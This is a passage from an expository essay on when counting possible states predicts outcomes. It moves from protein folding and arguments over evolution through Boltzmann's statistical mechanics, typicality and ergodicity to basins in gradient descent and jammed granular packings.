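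But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If no fast method exists, any given method, including whatever happens in a cell, will fail on some sequences, but these need not include the sequences found in nature. Bryngelson and colleagues suggest that either natural proteins settle into a state that is not the lowest, or evolution has selected sequences for which the lowest state is easy to find. Karplus adds that the difficulty comes from interactions between distant parts of the chain, and would vanish if each amino acid could find its place independently, as in the model of Zwanzig and colleagues. Rose considers the proofs an extreme example of how far mathematical models can be from actual proteins.

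The proofs also imply less about running time than many people assumed. Bryngelson and colleagues wrote that NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to check, require exponential time, but NP-hardness alone does not imply that. Even a proof that NP-hard problems cannot be solved quickly would not show that they need exponential time, because a running time can grow faster than every fixed power of the problem's size and still grow more slowly than an exponential.

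### When proteins get stuck

Evolution has not removed every trap. A protein on a rugged landscape may collapse quickly into a wrong but compact shape, then have to break some of its contacts before it can continue folding. Proteins called chaperonins help with this in cells. Dill and Chan explain how one chaperonin can help many different proteins without recognising their correct shapes, by pulling the stuck chain apart and letting it fold again. This works only because a fresh start has a reasonable chance of success, which it would not have on a golf-course landscape.

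Some proteins work in a state that is not their lowest-energy state, as Levinthal thought possible. Serpins, which block protein-cutting enzymes, fold into a shape with an exposed loop, although a shape with the loop tucked into the body would be more stable. When an enzyme cuts the loop, the serpin snaps into the more stable shape, dragging the enzyme along and disabling it. A serpin that folded directly into the more stable shape could not disable enzymes this way.

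Alpha-lytic protease, a bacterial enzyme that digests other proteins, is a more extreme case. Its folded state is less stable than its unfolded state, and persists only because a high barrier makes unfolding very slow. The same barrier slows folding. In 1998, Julie Sohl, Sheila Jaswal and David Agard estimated that the chain would take about 1,800 years to fold on its own. That is far too slow for a bacterium, so it makes the enzyme with an extra segment that lowers the barrier, and the enzyme destroys this segment once it has folded. Even without the segment, folding would take far less time than the 10<sup>27</sup> years of a blind search.

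Many proteins can also clump into amyloid, long fibres in which copies of a chain stack up in sheets. At high enough concentrations, amyloid is often more stable than the normal fold, and only kinetic barriers keep the protein from forming it. Amyloid deposits occur in Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes and other illnesses.

In all these cases, a warning that a protein has many ways to end up in the wrong state would have been correct. But no one could have predicted from the number of wrong shapes which proteins were at risk, or which wrong state they would reach. That depends on the barriers between particular states, and on how long it takes to cross them compared with the time available.

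### The same count applied to evolution

If only a small fraction of sequences fold, how did evolution find any of them? Critics of evolutionary theory posed this question numerically at about the time Levinthal was counting shapes, and mathematicians and biologists debated it in 1966 at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia. Murray Eden, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that there are about 10<sup>325</sup> possible chains of 250 amino acids, and estimated that only about 10<sup>52</sup> protein molecules had ever existed. A random sample of that size would include almost none of the possible chains.

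Eden thought evolution was still possible if useful proteins were very common, or if the space had some structure that made them easier to reach than we would expect from their numbers. The French mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger doubted that such structure existed. He compared a gene to a computer program, in which random changes to the text almost always cause a failure. This is a better objection than the count alone because it concerns the states next to a working one, which are the states that mutation produces.

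John Maynard Smith, a British biologist, published a reply in *Nature* in 1970. He compared evolution to a game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, with a real word at every step: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Most four-letter strings are not words, but this doesn't matter as long as the words connect. In the same way, evolution by natural selection can move through the space of proteins if the working ones form a network linked by single changes.

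Maynard Smith also gave a rough condition for such a network to extend a long way. If a protein has *N* neighbours that differ from it by one amino acid, and a fraction *f* of them work at least as well, then *fN* must be greater than 1. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, since each position could hold any of 19 others, so *f* must exceed about 1 in 1,900. The condition does not depend on the total number of possible proteins, so working proteins could be one in 10<sup>100</sup> of all sequences and still have plenty of working neighbours.

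In 2004, Haiwei Guo, Juno Choe and Lawrence Loeb reported that about a third of random single changes to a human DNA-repair enzyme inactivated it. The others left it working to some degree, so Schützenberger's comparison with computer programs fails at least for this enzyme. Even when many single changes leave a protein working, the order of changes can still matter. In 2006, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme about 100,000 times better at protecting against an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance increases at every step in only 18 of them. In the other 102, at least one mutation is useless or harmful until another is in place, which is much like frustration in a folding chain.

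Zwanzig and colleagues drew on evolution for their model, citing the biologist Richard Dawkins, who asked how long a monkey typing at random would need to produce "Methinks it is like a weasel", a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. With 27 possible characters in each place, it would take about 10<sup>40</sup> keystrokes. If correct letters stay fixed once typed, it takes about 105 rounds of 28 keystrokes, or roughly 3,000 keystrokes. This is the model of Zwanzig and colleagues with *k*<sub>0</sub> set to zero. It assumes too much as a model of evolution, because it has a fixed target and rewards every correct letter from the start. Maynard Smith's network has no target and requires only that each step works.

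Levinthal's and Eden's counts are sound arguments against blind search, but they don't show what happens instead, and supposing that some bias exists would not have been enough. In the model of Zwanzig and colleagues, "right" is only a label. If any one of the 3<sup>100</sup> shapes had an advantage of 2*kT* at each bond, the chain would find that shape in under a second, even if the shape were useless. To explain why proteins reach their working shapes, researchers had to find interactions that favour those shapes in particular and that act on small parts of the chain long before the whole is in place.

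## Whether the dynamics reaches the largest region

A gas spreads evenly through its container every time, though no interaction favours that spread in the way that particular interactions make a protein fold into its working shape. In 1877 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained the spread by counting the possible arrangements of the gas's molecules. Philosophers of physics still disagree about how much this count explains without an account of how the molecules move.

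### Boltzmann's count

If a box holds 100 particles and we record only which half each one is in, there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, possible arrangements. Of these, 100!/(*k*!(100 − *k*)!) have *k* particles on the left.

| Particles on the left | Arrangements | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> |
| 90 | 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> |
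| 70 | 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.002% |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 8% |
| 40 to 60 | 1.2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 96% |

This dominance grows quickly with the number of particles, *n*, because the number on the left usually differs from half by only about √*n*/2. That is 5 particles out of 100, but 50 out of 10,000. With 10,000 particles, fewer than one arrangement in 10<sup>88</sup> has less than 40% or more than 60% of them on the left.

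Boltzmann's own count also covered the particles' speeds. He divided the possible positions and momenta of one particle (momentum is mass times velocity) into small cells of equal size. The visible properties of the gas depend on how many particles occupy each cell and not on which ones, as Frigg and Werndl (2022), in *Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, explain. If *n*<sub>1</sub> particles are in cell 1, *n*<sub>2</sub> in cell 2 and so on up to cell *l*, the number of arrangements is

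*n*!/(*n*<sub>1</sub>! *n*<sub>2</sub>! … *n*<sub>*l*</sub>!).

For a fixed number of particles and a fixed total energy, a macrostate's volume is largest when the number of particles in each cell *j* is *n*<sub>*j*</sub> = α e<sup>−β*E*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>, where *E*<sub>*j*</sub> is the energy of a particle in that cell, and α and β are constants. This is the *Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution*, which describes the speeds of molecules in dilute gases. The *Boltzmann entropy* of a macrostate is a constant times the logarithm of its volume, so the largest macrostate also has the highest entropy. Boltzmann identified this macrostate with *equilibrium*, the state in which a gas stops visibly changing.

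Boltzmann assumed that a particle's energy depends only on its own cell, which is strictly true only if the particles exert no forces on one another. With strong forces, equilibrium may not be the macrostate his count predicts. Frigg gives the example of particles that gather into a lump under their mutual gravity instead of spreading out. The usual reply is that the particles speed up as they fall together, so the volume they gain in momentum makes up for the volume they lose in position. Frigg answers that whether the gain is large enough depends on the system.

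The largest macrostate also does not always fill most of the space. For the 100 particles, the largest macrostate is an exact 50–50 split, which covers only 8% of the arrangements. For 10,000 particles, an exact split covers 0.8%. Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the Approach to Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, deals with this by grouping equilibrium with the states close to it, as the band from 40 to 60 does here.

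### Why volume is a natural measure for a gas

In the cube factory, we had no reason to prefer side, area or volume. For a gas, *Liouville's theorem*, which follows from the laws of motion, gives us a reason to measure sets of states by their volume in the space of positions and momenta.

Let *H* be the energy of the gas as a function of its positions *q* and momenta *p*. In Hamilton's form of Newton's laws, each position changes at the rate ∂*H*/∂*p* and each momentum at the rate −∂*H*/∂*q*. A set of possible states of the gas forms a cloud of points in the state space, and each point moves by these rules. The cloud stretches along each *q* at the rate ∂²*H*/∂*q*∂*p*, and along the matching *p* at the rate −∂²*H*/∂*p*∂*q*. The two rates cancel, so the cloud can change its shape but not its volume.

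For example, particles moving freely along a line can be plotted as points by position and momentum. If the points start out filling a square, the faster particles pull ahead and the square becomes a parallelogram of the same area. Friction would slow every particle and shrink that area, so Liouville's theorem does not cover systems with friction.

The result depends on the choice of variables. If we plot falling balls by height and kinetic energy instead of height and momentum, the cloud of points grows in area as the balls speed up. A uniform distribution over height and momentum stays uniform, but one over height and kinetic energy does not.

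A preserved measure is not enough to predict that a gas started in one half of a box will spread out. Liouville's theorem implies that the set of states the gas might be in never grows in volume. If 100 particles start on the left, this set fills only one part in 2<sup>100</sup> of the volume of available states, and it still does after the gas has spread. The set can look spread out only in the way a drop of ink does when stirring draws it into fine threads throughout a glass of water. Whether the set is drawn out this way depends on the dynamics.

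### Three arguments from typicality

Joel Lebowitz, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì use typicality to explain why a gas spreads. They argue that a gas approaches equilibrium because the overwhelming majority of such systems do. Frigg finds three different arguments in their writings.

The simplest argument, based only on size, is that the gas will reach equilibrium because nearly all its possible states are equilibrium states. Frigg rejects this because it ignores the dynamics, and gives examples of systems for which it fails. In a set of weights on separate springs, each weight keeps its own energy forever, no matter how few of the possible states divide the energy that way. Frigg also recounts an even simpler counterexample from the philosopher Jos Uffink. A gas's path through its state space is a line with no volume, so almost all states lie off that line, but the gas never leaves it.

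In a more detailed argument, Lebowitz and Goldstein hold that the states whose entropy will fall make up a tiny fraction of any macrostate, and that this fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of molecules grows. This would be close to what we need, but they seem to infer it from the enormous differences in size between macrostates. Frigg objects that these sizes do not determine how paths run from one macrostate to another. The physicist David Lavis told him that numerical work on a simple model, the baker's gas, suggests that entropy-increasing states are not typical inside its low-entropy macrostates.

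The argument Frigg considers promising adds a premise about the dynamics, that the system's law of motion is typical of all possible laws. Together with the premise that equilibrium states are typical, this is meant to show that typical starting states lead to equilibrium. Goldstein and Zanghì told Frigg that they had meant something like this and did not endorse the other two arguments.

Calling a law of motion typical requires comparing the sizes of sets of laws. The space of all energy functions *H* has no natural volume, so Frigg uses a topological notion of size. A set is *meagre* if it is a union of countably many sets, each so thin that it fills no region even approximately. *Integrable* systems, such as the separate springs, have a conserved quantity for every independent way they can move. Lawrence Markus and Kenneth Meyer proved in 1974 that these systems form a meagre set. Frigg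 infers that typical systems are chaotic in at least part of their state space, though he knows of no strict proof of this step.

Even if part of the space is chaotic, most starting states might still be stuck. Markus and Meyer also proved that *ergodic* systems, whose paths spend time in each region in proportion to its size, are meagre. By this standard, a typical system is neither completely regular nor completely ergodic.

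### Ergodicity and time spent in equilibrium

Ergodicity was the traditional way to connect the count with the dynamics. If a region fills 96% of the space, almost every path of an ergodic system spends 96% of its time there in the long run. But many real systems are not ergodic, so in 1998 the philosopher Peter Vranas proposed a weaker condition, *epsilon-ergodicity*, which requires a system to be ergodic on all but a tiny fraction ε of its state space.

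*When Does a Boltzmannian Equilibrium Exist?* (Werndl and Frigg 2023) describes a particle that can meet this condition as it bounces around a mushroom-shaped box. The box has a rectangular stem below a cap shaped like half an ellipse. Leonid Bunimovich proved that the particle moves ergodically from some starting states and in a regular or mixed way from others. The second group shrinks to nothing as the stem moves toward the edge of the cap. When the stem is nearly at the edge, all but a small set of starting states lead to ergodic motion, though that set still has positive measure.

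In *Demystifying typicality*, Frigg and Werndl (2012) use epsilon-ergodicity to complete the typicality argument. They claim that epsilon-ergodic energy functions are typical for gases, when closeness between energy functions is judged by both their values and their derivatives. Equilibrium states are also typical, so typical starting states should approach equilibrium and stay there. Plausibility arguments and numerical evidence support epsilon-ergodicity in real gases, but Werndl and Frigg acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous proof for dilute gases.

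Even a proof that almost all states lead to the largest region would not be enough. The states with all 100 particles on the left make up only one part in 2<sup>100</sup> of the space, so a set of exceptions that fills just a billionth of the space could contain all of them. We need to know that exceptions are rare among the states in which the gas might start.

Werndl and Frigg (2015), in *Rethinking Boltzmannian Equilibrium*, reverse the relation between size and time. They define equilibrium as a macrostate *M* in which the system spends at least a share α of its time, for all starting states except a fraction ε, with α above one half. Their theorem says that *M* must then be large:

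μ(*M*) ≥ α(1 − ε).

When the dynamics preserves the measure, the share of time a system spends in *M*, averaged over all starting states, equals μ(*M*). If that share is at least α for a fraction 1 − ε of starting states, then μ(*M*) is at least α(1 − ε). For example, if a system spends 99% of its time in *M* from 99% of starting states, *M* must fill at least 98% of the space. The proof does not depend on the forces between particles, so it also applies to liquids and solids, where Boltzmann's count does not.

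A region can fill most of the state space without the process spending most of its time there. Werndl and Frigg give the example of a pendulum with a lamp attached. The lamp is red when the pendulum is on the right and swinging back toward the middle, and white the rest of the time. White states fill three-quarters of the state space, and the pendulum spends three-quarters of its time in them wherever it starts. If a wall is added at the midpoint and the pendulum bounces off it, white states still fill three-quarters of the space. But a pendulum that starts on the right now stays there, and its lamp is white only half the time. If the pendulum starts on the left, the lamp is always white.

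Reichert's theorem does give such a guarantee when the region fills almost all of the space, but not for starts in a small corner.

An *ideal gas*, whose particles never interact, shows how a conserved quantity can keep a process from reaching the largest region. The particles spread evenly through the box, but each one keeps its speed forever, so the speeds never reach the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution unless they started with it. Yet Boltzmann's count, which predicts that distribution, is strictly valid only for particles without forces between them. A dilute gas can reach the distribution because its particles collide. Werndl and Frigg conclude that an ideal gas still has an equilibrium if we restrict the space to states with its starting distribution of momenta and count only arrangements of positions.

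### What defenders of typicality reply

Lazarovici and Reichert (2014), in *Typicality, Irreversibility and the Status of Macroscopic Laws*, reply that typicality is continuous with Boltzmann's *H-theorem* of 1872, and that it is a misconception to treat it as an alternative to his more dynamical work. The theorem describes how collisions change the velocities in a dilute gas. If the velocities of molecules about to collide are uncorrelated, their distribution approaches the Maxwell–Boltzmann one. Read as a typicality statement, the theorem is that this happens for typical starting states.

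Goldstein calls the appeal to ergodicity "thoroughly misguided". If almost all states of a given energy look the same, averaging over them gives the right equilibrium values whether or not the system is ergodic. This is correct, but it doesn't show that a gas in a corner will leave it. Goldstein's stronger point is that ergodicity concerns infinitely long runs, in which a gas visits every region of its state space. To spread out, a gas needs to reach only one enormous region, which takes far less time.

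Others who favour typicality accept that they need a separate premise about the dynamics. In *Typicality of Dynamics and Laws of Nature*, Filomeno argues that the starting state and the law of motion must both be typical. Filomeno counts this as an advantage because the same large-scale pattern then appears under almost any law. *The Ergodic Hypothesis* (2023) combines the two approaches by treating the ergodic hypothesis as a statement about typicality.

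The two sides now disagree mainly about how much we must say about the dynamics. Goldstein asks only that the motion not be "ridiculously special", while Frigg wants a stated property that distinguishes systems that spread from those that don't. We can accept Goldstein's standard for a gas because experiments have shown for centuries that gases spread. We have no such record for an unfamiliar process, so anyone who uses a count to predict its outcome has to supply the property Frigg asks for.

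### Who decides which sets are negligible

Typicality arguments ignore sets of tiny measure, so they must justify their choice of measure. The usual justification is that whatever is typical now should still be typical later, which requires a measure that the dynamics preserves. For a gas, the dynamics preserves volume, but it may preserve other measures too. Werndl (2013) points out in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* that if nothing moves, for instance, the dynamics preserves every measure. Zanghì replies that volume is the only measure that all Hamiltonian dynamics preserve. Frigg asks why this should matter for a system that follows only one of them.

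A preserved measure need not be uniform either. Werndl's example is the *logistic map*, which repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The map preserves a measure with density 1/(π√(*x*(1 − *x*))), which is highest near 0 and 1. A typical sequence spends about 20% of its steps in the lowest tenth of the range and about 6% in the middle tenth, whereas counting equal intervals would predict 10% in each.

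Werndl bases her own justification on what experimenters can do. The philosopher David Malament and the mathematician Sandy Zabell argued in 1980 that nobody can prepare a gas accurately enough to produce a starting distribution that changes abruptly when shifted slightly. Any distribution that doesn't change abruptly in this way gives zero probability to every set of zero volume. Werndl shows that volume is then a suitable typicality measure, and that the same sets are typical under any other suitable measure.

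Critics reply that the state of a gas after its preparation also depends on its exact state beforehand, which the experimenter does not control. Werndl thinks this reply misses the point about accuracy. Another difficulty is that the agreement covers only sets of zero volume, while many of the exceptions that matter in a gas have a small but positive volume. An experimenter who puts all 100 particles on the left uses an acceptable distribution, yet it gives probability 1 to a set that fills one part in 2<sup>100</sup> of the space. Werndl has a second theorem for small exceptions, with a different condition on the starting distributions.

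### The Kac ring

The mathematician Mark Kac devised a model simple enough to follow at every step. In it, *n* balls, each white or black, sit at equal distances around a ring, and some of the *n* edges between neighbouring places are marked. At each step every ball moves one place counterclockwise, and a ball that crosses a marked edge changes colour. We can think of the colour as a molecule's velocity and a marked edge as a collision. The rule involves no chance and can run backwards, so two different states never lead to the same state.

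Start with 1,000 white balls, and mark 100 of the edges at random. Let Δ(*t*) be the number of white balls minus the number of black ones after *t* steps, divided by 1,000. To predict it, assume that a tenth of the white balls and a tenth of the black ones are about to cross a marked edge at every step. Boltzmann made a similar assumption about molecules before a collision. A tenth of each colour then switches, so

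Δ(*t* + 1) = 0.8 Δ(*t*), and therefore Δ(*t*) = 0.8<sup>*t*</sup>.

The imbalance is predicted to fall to about a tenth after 10 steps and about a hundredth after 20. The average imbalance over all ways of placing the marks follows this prediction closely at first, though the imbalance in a single ring can differ from the prediction by several hundredths.

The imbalance recovers completely after 1,000 steps, although the formula predicts that it never will. By then every ball has crossed each edge once, so it has changed colour 100 times and is white again. With an odd number of marks, all the balls would be black at that point and white again after another 1,000 steps. Whatever the marks and starting colours, a ring of *n* balls returns exactly to its start after 2*n* steps.

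The state of the ring after 999 steps shows why the prediction fails. Each ball has crossed every edge except the one in front of it, so it is black if that edge has a mark and white if not. On the next step, all 100 black balls change colour and none of the white ones do. The formula predicts that the imbalance will fall from 0.8 to 0.64, but it rises to 1.

In 2,000 steps the ring passes through at most 2,000 of the roughly 10<sup>301</sup> possible colourings, so it is far from ergodic. It still reaches an even mixture within a few dozen steps and stays near it for most of the cycle. A system can therefore reach the largest region while exploring only a tiny part of its space. Some rings are exceptions. In Werndl and Frigg's example, every edge has a mark, so if all the balls start white, they all turn black, then white, and so on forever.

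*Typical = Random* also uses the Kac ring to model irreversible behaviour. In this model, only coarse quantities, such as the share of white balls, behave irreversibly, and they do so with high probability rather than certainty.

A theorem of Poincaré's implies that an isolated gas in a box also eventually returns to near its starting state, so statistical mechanics can justify only an approximate version of the rule that entropy never falls. The return usually takes far too long to matter. If 100 particles were rearranged at random every second, they would all be in the left half of the box about once every 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years.

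### Systems that fail to spread

In 1955 a report by Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam described one of the first computer experiments in physics, which Mary Tsingou had programmed. They simulated a chain of masses joined by springs. If the force of each spring is proportional to its stretch, the chain vibrates in independent patterns called *modes*, and each mode keeps its energy. The team made the force slightly out of proportion to the stretch, so that the modes could exchange energy, and started the chain with all the energy in the slowest mode.

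They expected the energy to spread evenly over all the modes, as counting the ways to share it would suggest. Instead, it moved into a few other slow modes, and then nearly all of it returned to the first one. A small interaction between the modes had removed the exact conservation laws, but the chain did not reach the largest region in the time they simulated.

Later work suggested that the energy does spread as the count predicts, but that this can take a very long time. In 1966 Felix Izrailev and Boris Chirikov argued that the motion becomes chaotic, and the energy spreads, once the chain vibrates strongly enough. In 2015 Miguel Onorato and colleagues argued that the energy eventually spreads even in weakly vibrating chains, but extremely slowly.

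Andrei Kolmogorov, Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser had meanwhile developed what is now called *KAM theory*, which describes integrable systems under a small disturbance. Each path of an integrable system winds around a doughnut-shaped surface, or *torus*, determined by the system's conserved quantities. They proved that when the disturbance is small enough, most of these tori survive in slightly distorted form. A path that starts on a surviving torus stays on it forever, even though the original quantities are no longer conserved.

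Whether the tori block other paths depends on *f*, the number of independent ways the system can move. The states with a given energy form a space of 2*f* − 1 dimensions. A wall across that space needs 2*f* − 2 dimensions, and a torus has *f*. For *f* = 2, the tori are two-dimensional walls in a three-dimensional space, so they trap the paths between them. For *f* = 3, a wall would need four dimensions but a torus has three, so a path can get around it, as a fly can get around a wire stretched across a room. Physicists call this slow wandering *Arnold diffusion*.

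Frigg's version of the typicality argument depends on such wandering and on three conjectures about it. These are that the wandering paths of every non-integrable system with *f* above 2 form a single connected web, that this web fills most of the space, and that motion on it is ergodic. In simulations of simple systems, the tori occupy a smaller share of the space as *f* grows, which supports the second conjecture. KAM theory is also a weaker objection in the case of gases than it may appear, because its proofs cover only disturbances below a limit that shrinks rapidly as the number of particles grows. None of this shows how long the wandering takes, and it could take far longer than anyone could wait.

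### The same count applied to the past

Suppose we find a gas partly spread out at noon, and only a tiny fraction ε of the states in its macrostate lead to lower entropy. We would correctly predict that the gas will keep spreading. But under the laws of motion, a gas retraces its path if we reverse every velocity. This reversal pairs each state heading for lower entropy with one that came from lower entropy, so the states that came from lower entropy are also only a fraction ε of the macrostate. At least 1 − 2ε of the states therefore had higher entropy before noon and will have higher entropy after it.

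Counting outcomes therefore implies that the gas was more evenly spread at eleven than at noon. Anyone who saw the gas released from the left half of the box would know this is wrong. The method gives its conclusion about the past as high a probability as its prediction about the future, but only the prediction is correct.

The usual remedy is the *Past Hypothesis*, a name from the philosopher David Albert's book *Time and Chance* (2000). It says that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. We should then count only those states that fit both what we see now and this beginning. If *M* is the present macrostate and *P* is the set of states that the original macrostate could have evolved into by now, the probability of a set *C* inside *M* is

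μ(*C* ∩ *P*)/μ(*M* ∩ *P*),

instead of μ(*C*)/μ(*M*). For the gas in the box, we would count only states that developed from a gas in the left half. This rules out the false history at once.

It also makes the forecast harder to justify. The count now covers only a tiny part of the macrostate, and entropy-decreasing states could be common in that part even if they are rare in the whole. Albert assumes that these states are scattered in tiny clusters all over the macrostate, so they should be no more common in the part we count than in the whole. Frigg replies that whether this holds depends on the dynamics, and that nobody has shown that it holds in general.

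Frigg and Werndl review other objections. The philosopher John Earman argues that Boltzmann's entropy is not well enough defined for the universe in standard cosmology, so the hypothesis is "not even false". Eric Winsberg objects that entropy can rise in the universe as a whole without rising in a small system such as a laboratory gas. Huw Price thinks the low-entropy beginning itself needs an explanation, but Craig Callender disagrees. Someone who only wants to predict how a laboratory gas will behave can avoid the cosmology by starting from the state in which the experimenter prepared it, but still has to show that the dynamics spreads that state out.

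### When the count is enough

Counting states gives a good forecast if the dynamics preserves the measure, no conserved quantity keeps the system out of the largest region, the system has enough time to get there, and its starting state has no special relation to the outcome. We can check each condition with a deck of cards, which has 52! (about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup>) possible orders.

A shuffle that ignores the cards' faces preserves the measure, because if all orders are equally likely before the shuffle, they are equally likely after it. Sorting the cards by suit and rank does not preserve it, because sorting turns every order into the same one.

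Cutting a deck, by moving some cards from the top to the bottom, preserves the measure, but it also keeps the cards in the same order around a circle. We can therefore reach only 52 orders, however many times we cut. A count over those 52 may still be useful, as a count of positions is for an ideal gas.

Riffle shuffles, which split the deck and interleave the two parts irregularly, can reach every order, but it takes several riffles before all orders are about equally likely. In 1992 Dave Bayer and Persi Diaconis calculated the largest error in any event's probability that results from treating all orders as equally likely. For a deck that starts in a known order, this error is 0.92 after five riffles, 0.33 after seven and 0.04 after ten.

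A skilled dealer can also interleave the two halves perfectly, one card at a time. Eight such shuffles that keep the top card on top return the deck to its original order. The dealer knows exactly what each shuffle does, so they can choose a starting order that looks thoroughly mixed but ends up in whatever order they want. A gas can have such a starting state too. If we could reverse every velocity in a gas that had just spread from the left half of a box, it would look as evenly spread as before, but all of it would return to the left half.

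## Measuring basins when the process optimizes

Gradient descent does not preserve the measure, so it is more like sorting a deck of cards than shuffling it. It repeatedly moves parameters θ in the direction that lowers some quantity *L* fastest. We call *L* the *loss* when the parameters belong to a neural network and the *energy* when they are the positions of particles.

### Descent changes volumes

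If the steps are very small, each parameter θ<sub>*i*</sub> changes smoothly at the rate −∂*L*/∂θ<sub>*i*</sub>. A small cloud of starting points then stretches along θ<sub>*i*</sub> at the rate −∂²*L*/∂θ<sub>*i*</sub>², and its volume *V* changes at the relative rate

(1/*V*) d*V*/d*t* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ∂²*L*/∂θ<sub>*i*</sub>².

In Liouville's theorem, every stretch in a position cancels a squeeze in the matching momentum. Descent has no such cancellation, because the loss near a minimum curves upward in every direction, so the cloud shrinks in every direction. If descent halves the distance to the minimum along each of 100 directions, the cloud's volume falls by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If descent runs forever, the cloud shrinks to a single point.

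Descent can also expand volumes. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (2026) gives a pair of one-dimensional examples. An interval shrinks to half its length in time ln 2 when the loss is *x*²/2, a valley, and grows to four times its length in time ln 4 when the loss is −*x*²/2, a hilltop. Because descent changes volumes, physicists' reason for giving equal probability to equal volumes of a gas's state space doesn't apply to the end states of descent.

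We have to measure basins instead. In the row of ten states, for example, the ridge at state 8 determines which starting points lead to each resting place, and making either valley deeper would not change how often the process ends in it.

Real networks also have many directions in which the loss hardly curves. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, trained a small network with 4,810 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and calculated how a tiny shift in the starting parameters would change the trained ones. Training magnified the shift along about 500 directions, reduced it along about 750, and left it almost unchanged along roughly 3,000 others. Shifts in those last directions barely affected the network's answers on ordinary digits, but did affect its answers on random noise and on images with inverted colours.

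Along these flat directions, the trained parameters keep their starting distribution. A forecast can use that distribution as its measure, but the distribution depends on how programmers set the initial parameters and need not be uniform.

### Adding noise

Many optimizing processes also involve random disturbances. The standard model is *Langevin dynamics*, in which the parameters move downhill and receive random kicks of equal strength in all directions. The *temperature* *T* sets the strength of the kicks.

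Let *p*(θ) be the probability density of the parameters. The slope carries probability downhill with a flow of −*p*∇*L*, and the kicks spread it from crowded places to emptier ones with a flow of −*T*∇*p*. The distribution settles when the two flows cancel, which happens when

*p*(θ) ∝ e<sup>−*L*(θ)/*T*</sup>.

Now suppose that all the good states have one loss, all the bad states have a loss higher by Δ, and the two regions have volumes *V*<sub>good</sub> and *V*<sub>bad</sub>. After settling,

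P(bad)/P(good) = (*V*<sub>bad</sub>/*V*<sub>good</sub>) e<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>.

The two are equally likely when Δ = *T* ln(*V*<sub>bad</sub>/*V*<sub>good</sub>).

| Bad states outnumber good ones by | Loss gap at which they are equally likely |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 13.8*T* |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 69*T* |
| 10<sup>300</sup> | 691*T* |

A millionfold majority of bad states therefore loses its advantage once their loss is about 14*T* higher than that of the good states. With a gap of 10*T*, the process would still be in a bad state 98% of the time. With a gap of 20*T*, it would be in a good state 99.8% of the time. The gap needed to offset a majority grows only with the logarithm of its size, which is why small energy penalties at each bond could outweigh 3<sup>100</sup> shapes in the protein model of Zwanzig and colleagues. But if good and bad states have the same loss, the exponential factor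 is 1, and the probability that the settled process is in a bad state equals the bad states' share of the original count.

Lowering the temperature favours the good states more strongly, but makes them harder to reach because the process takes longer to settle. The physicist Hendrik Kramers showed in 1940 that the time to cross a barrier of height *B* grows roughly as e<sup>*B*/*T*</sup>. Suppose the bad states outnumber the good ones a million to one. The temperature must then be below about 1/14 of the loss gap for the process to be more likely to settle in a good state. If the barrier out of the bad region is twice as high as the gap, *B* is 28*T* at that temperature, and the factor e<sup>*B*/*T*</sup> is about 10<sup>12</sup>.

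Settling can be slow even without barriers. If the bad region is flat, like the golf course in Levinthal's count, the process searches almost blindly until it reaches the edge of the good region. A common remedy is to start at a high temperature and cool gradually. In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman proved that this reaches the lowest states if the temperature falls no faster than a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of steps. On that schedule, halving the temperature requires squaring the number of steps.

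Langevin weighting also depends on the kind of noise. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that the noise in real training is stronger in directions where the loss curves more steeply, and that the settled density then no longer depends on the loss alone. In a valley with loss *hx*²/2, for example, noise of strength *T* spreads the parameter around the minimum with variance *T*/*h*, so for a fixed *T* the parameter stays closer to the minimum in a steeper valley. If the noise is instead proportional to the curvature, with *T* = *ch*, the variance is *c* in every valley. Moving a given distance from the minimum is then equally likely along a steep direction and a shallow one, though the loss rises far more along the steep one.

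If a process stops before it settles, the noise may spread it out within its starting basin, but which basin it ends up in still depends mostly on where it started. To predict the basin, we have to know how large the basins are.

### Are all packings equally likely?

Physicists have measured basins most thoroughly in jammed packings. Grains lose energy through friction and collisions, so Liouville's theorem gives no reason to assume that their stable packings are equally likely. In 1989, Sam Edwards and R. B. S. Oakeshott nevertheless conjectured that all stable packings of the same grains in the same volume are equally likely, and that the logarithm of their number plays the role of entropy. According to the review *Edwards Statistical Mechanics for Jammed Granular Matter* (2016), the theory assumes that the system is ergodic and that its microstates are equally probable.

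If grains can also change their total volume, for example when someone taps the container, Edwards's theory predicts that

P(*V*) ∝ Ω(*V*) e<sup>−*V*/χ</sup>,

where Ω(*V*) is the number of stable packings with volume *V*. This has the same form as Langevin weighting, with volume in place of loss and a quantity χ, the *compactivity*, in place of temperature.

Experiments support this formula. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Critical evaluations of different implementations of Edwards volume ensemble*, compared pairs of packings prepared at different compactivities. The theory predicts that the logarithm of the ratio of the two volume distributions is linear in *V*, and it was for every pair. *Statistical equivalence of reduced gravity and enhanced friction in granular packings* (2026) reports that packings of different kinds of particle reached the same compactivity when driven at the same intensity.

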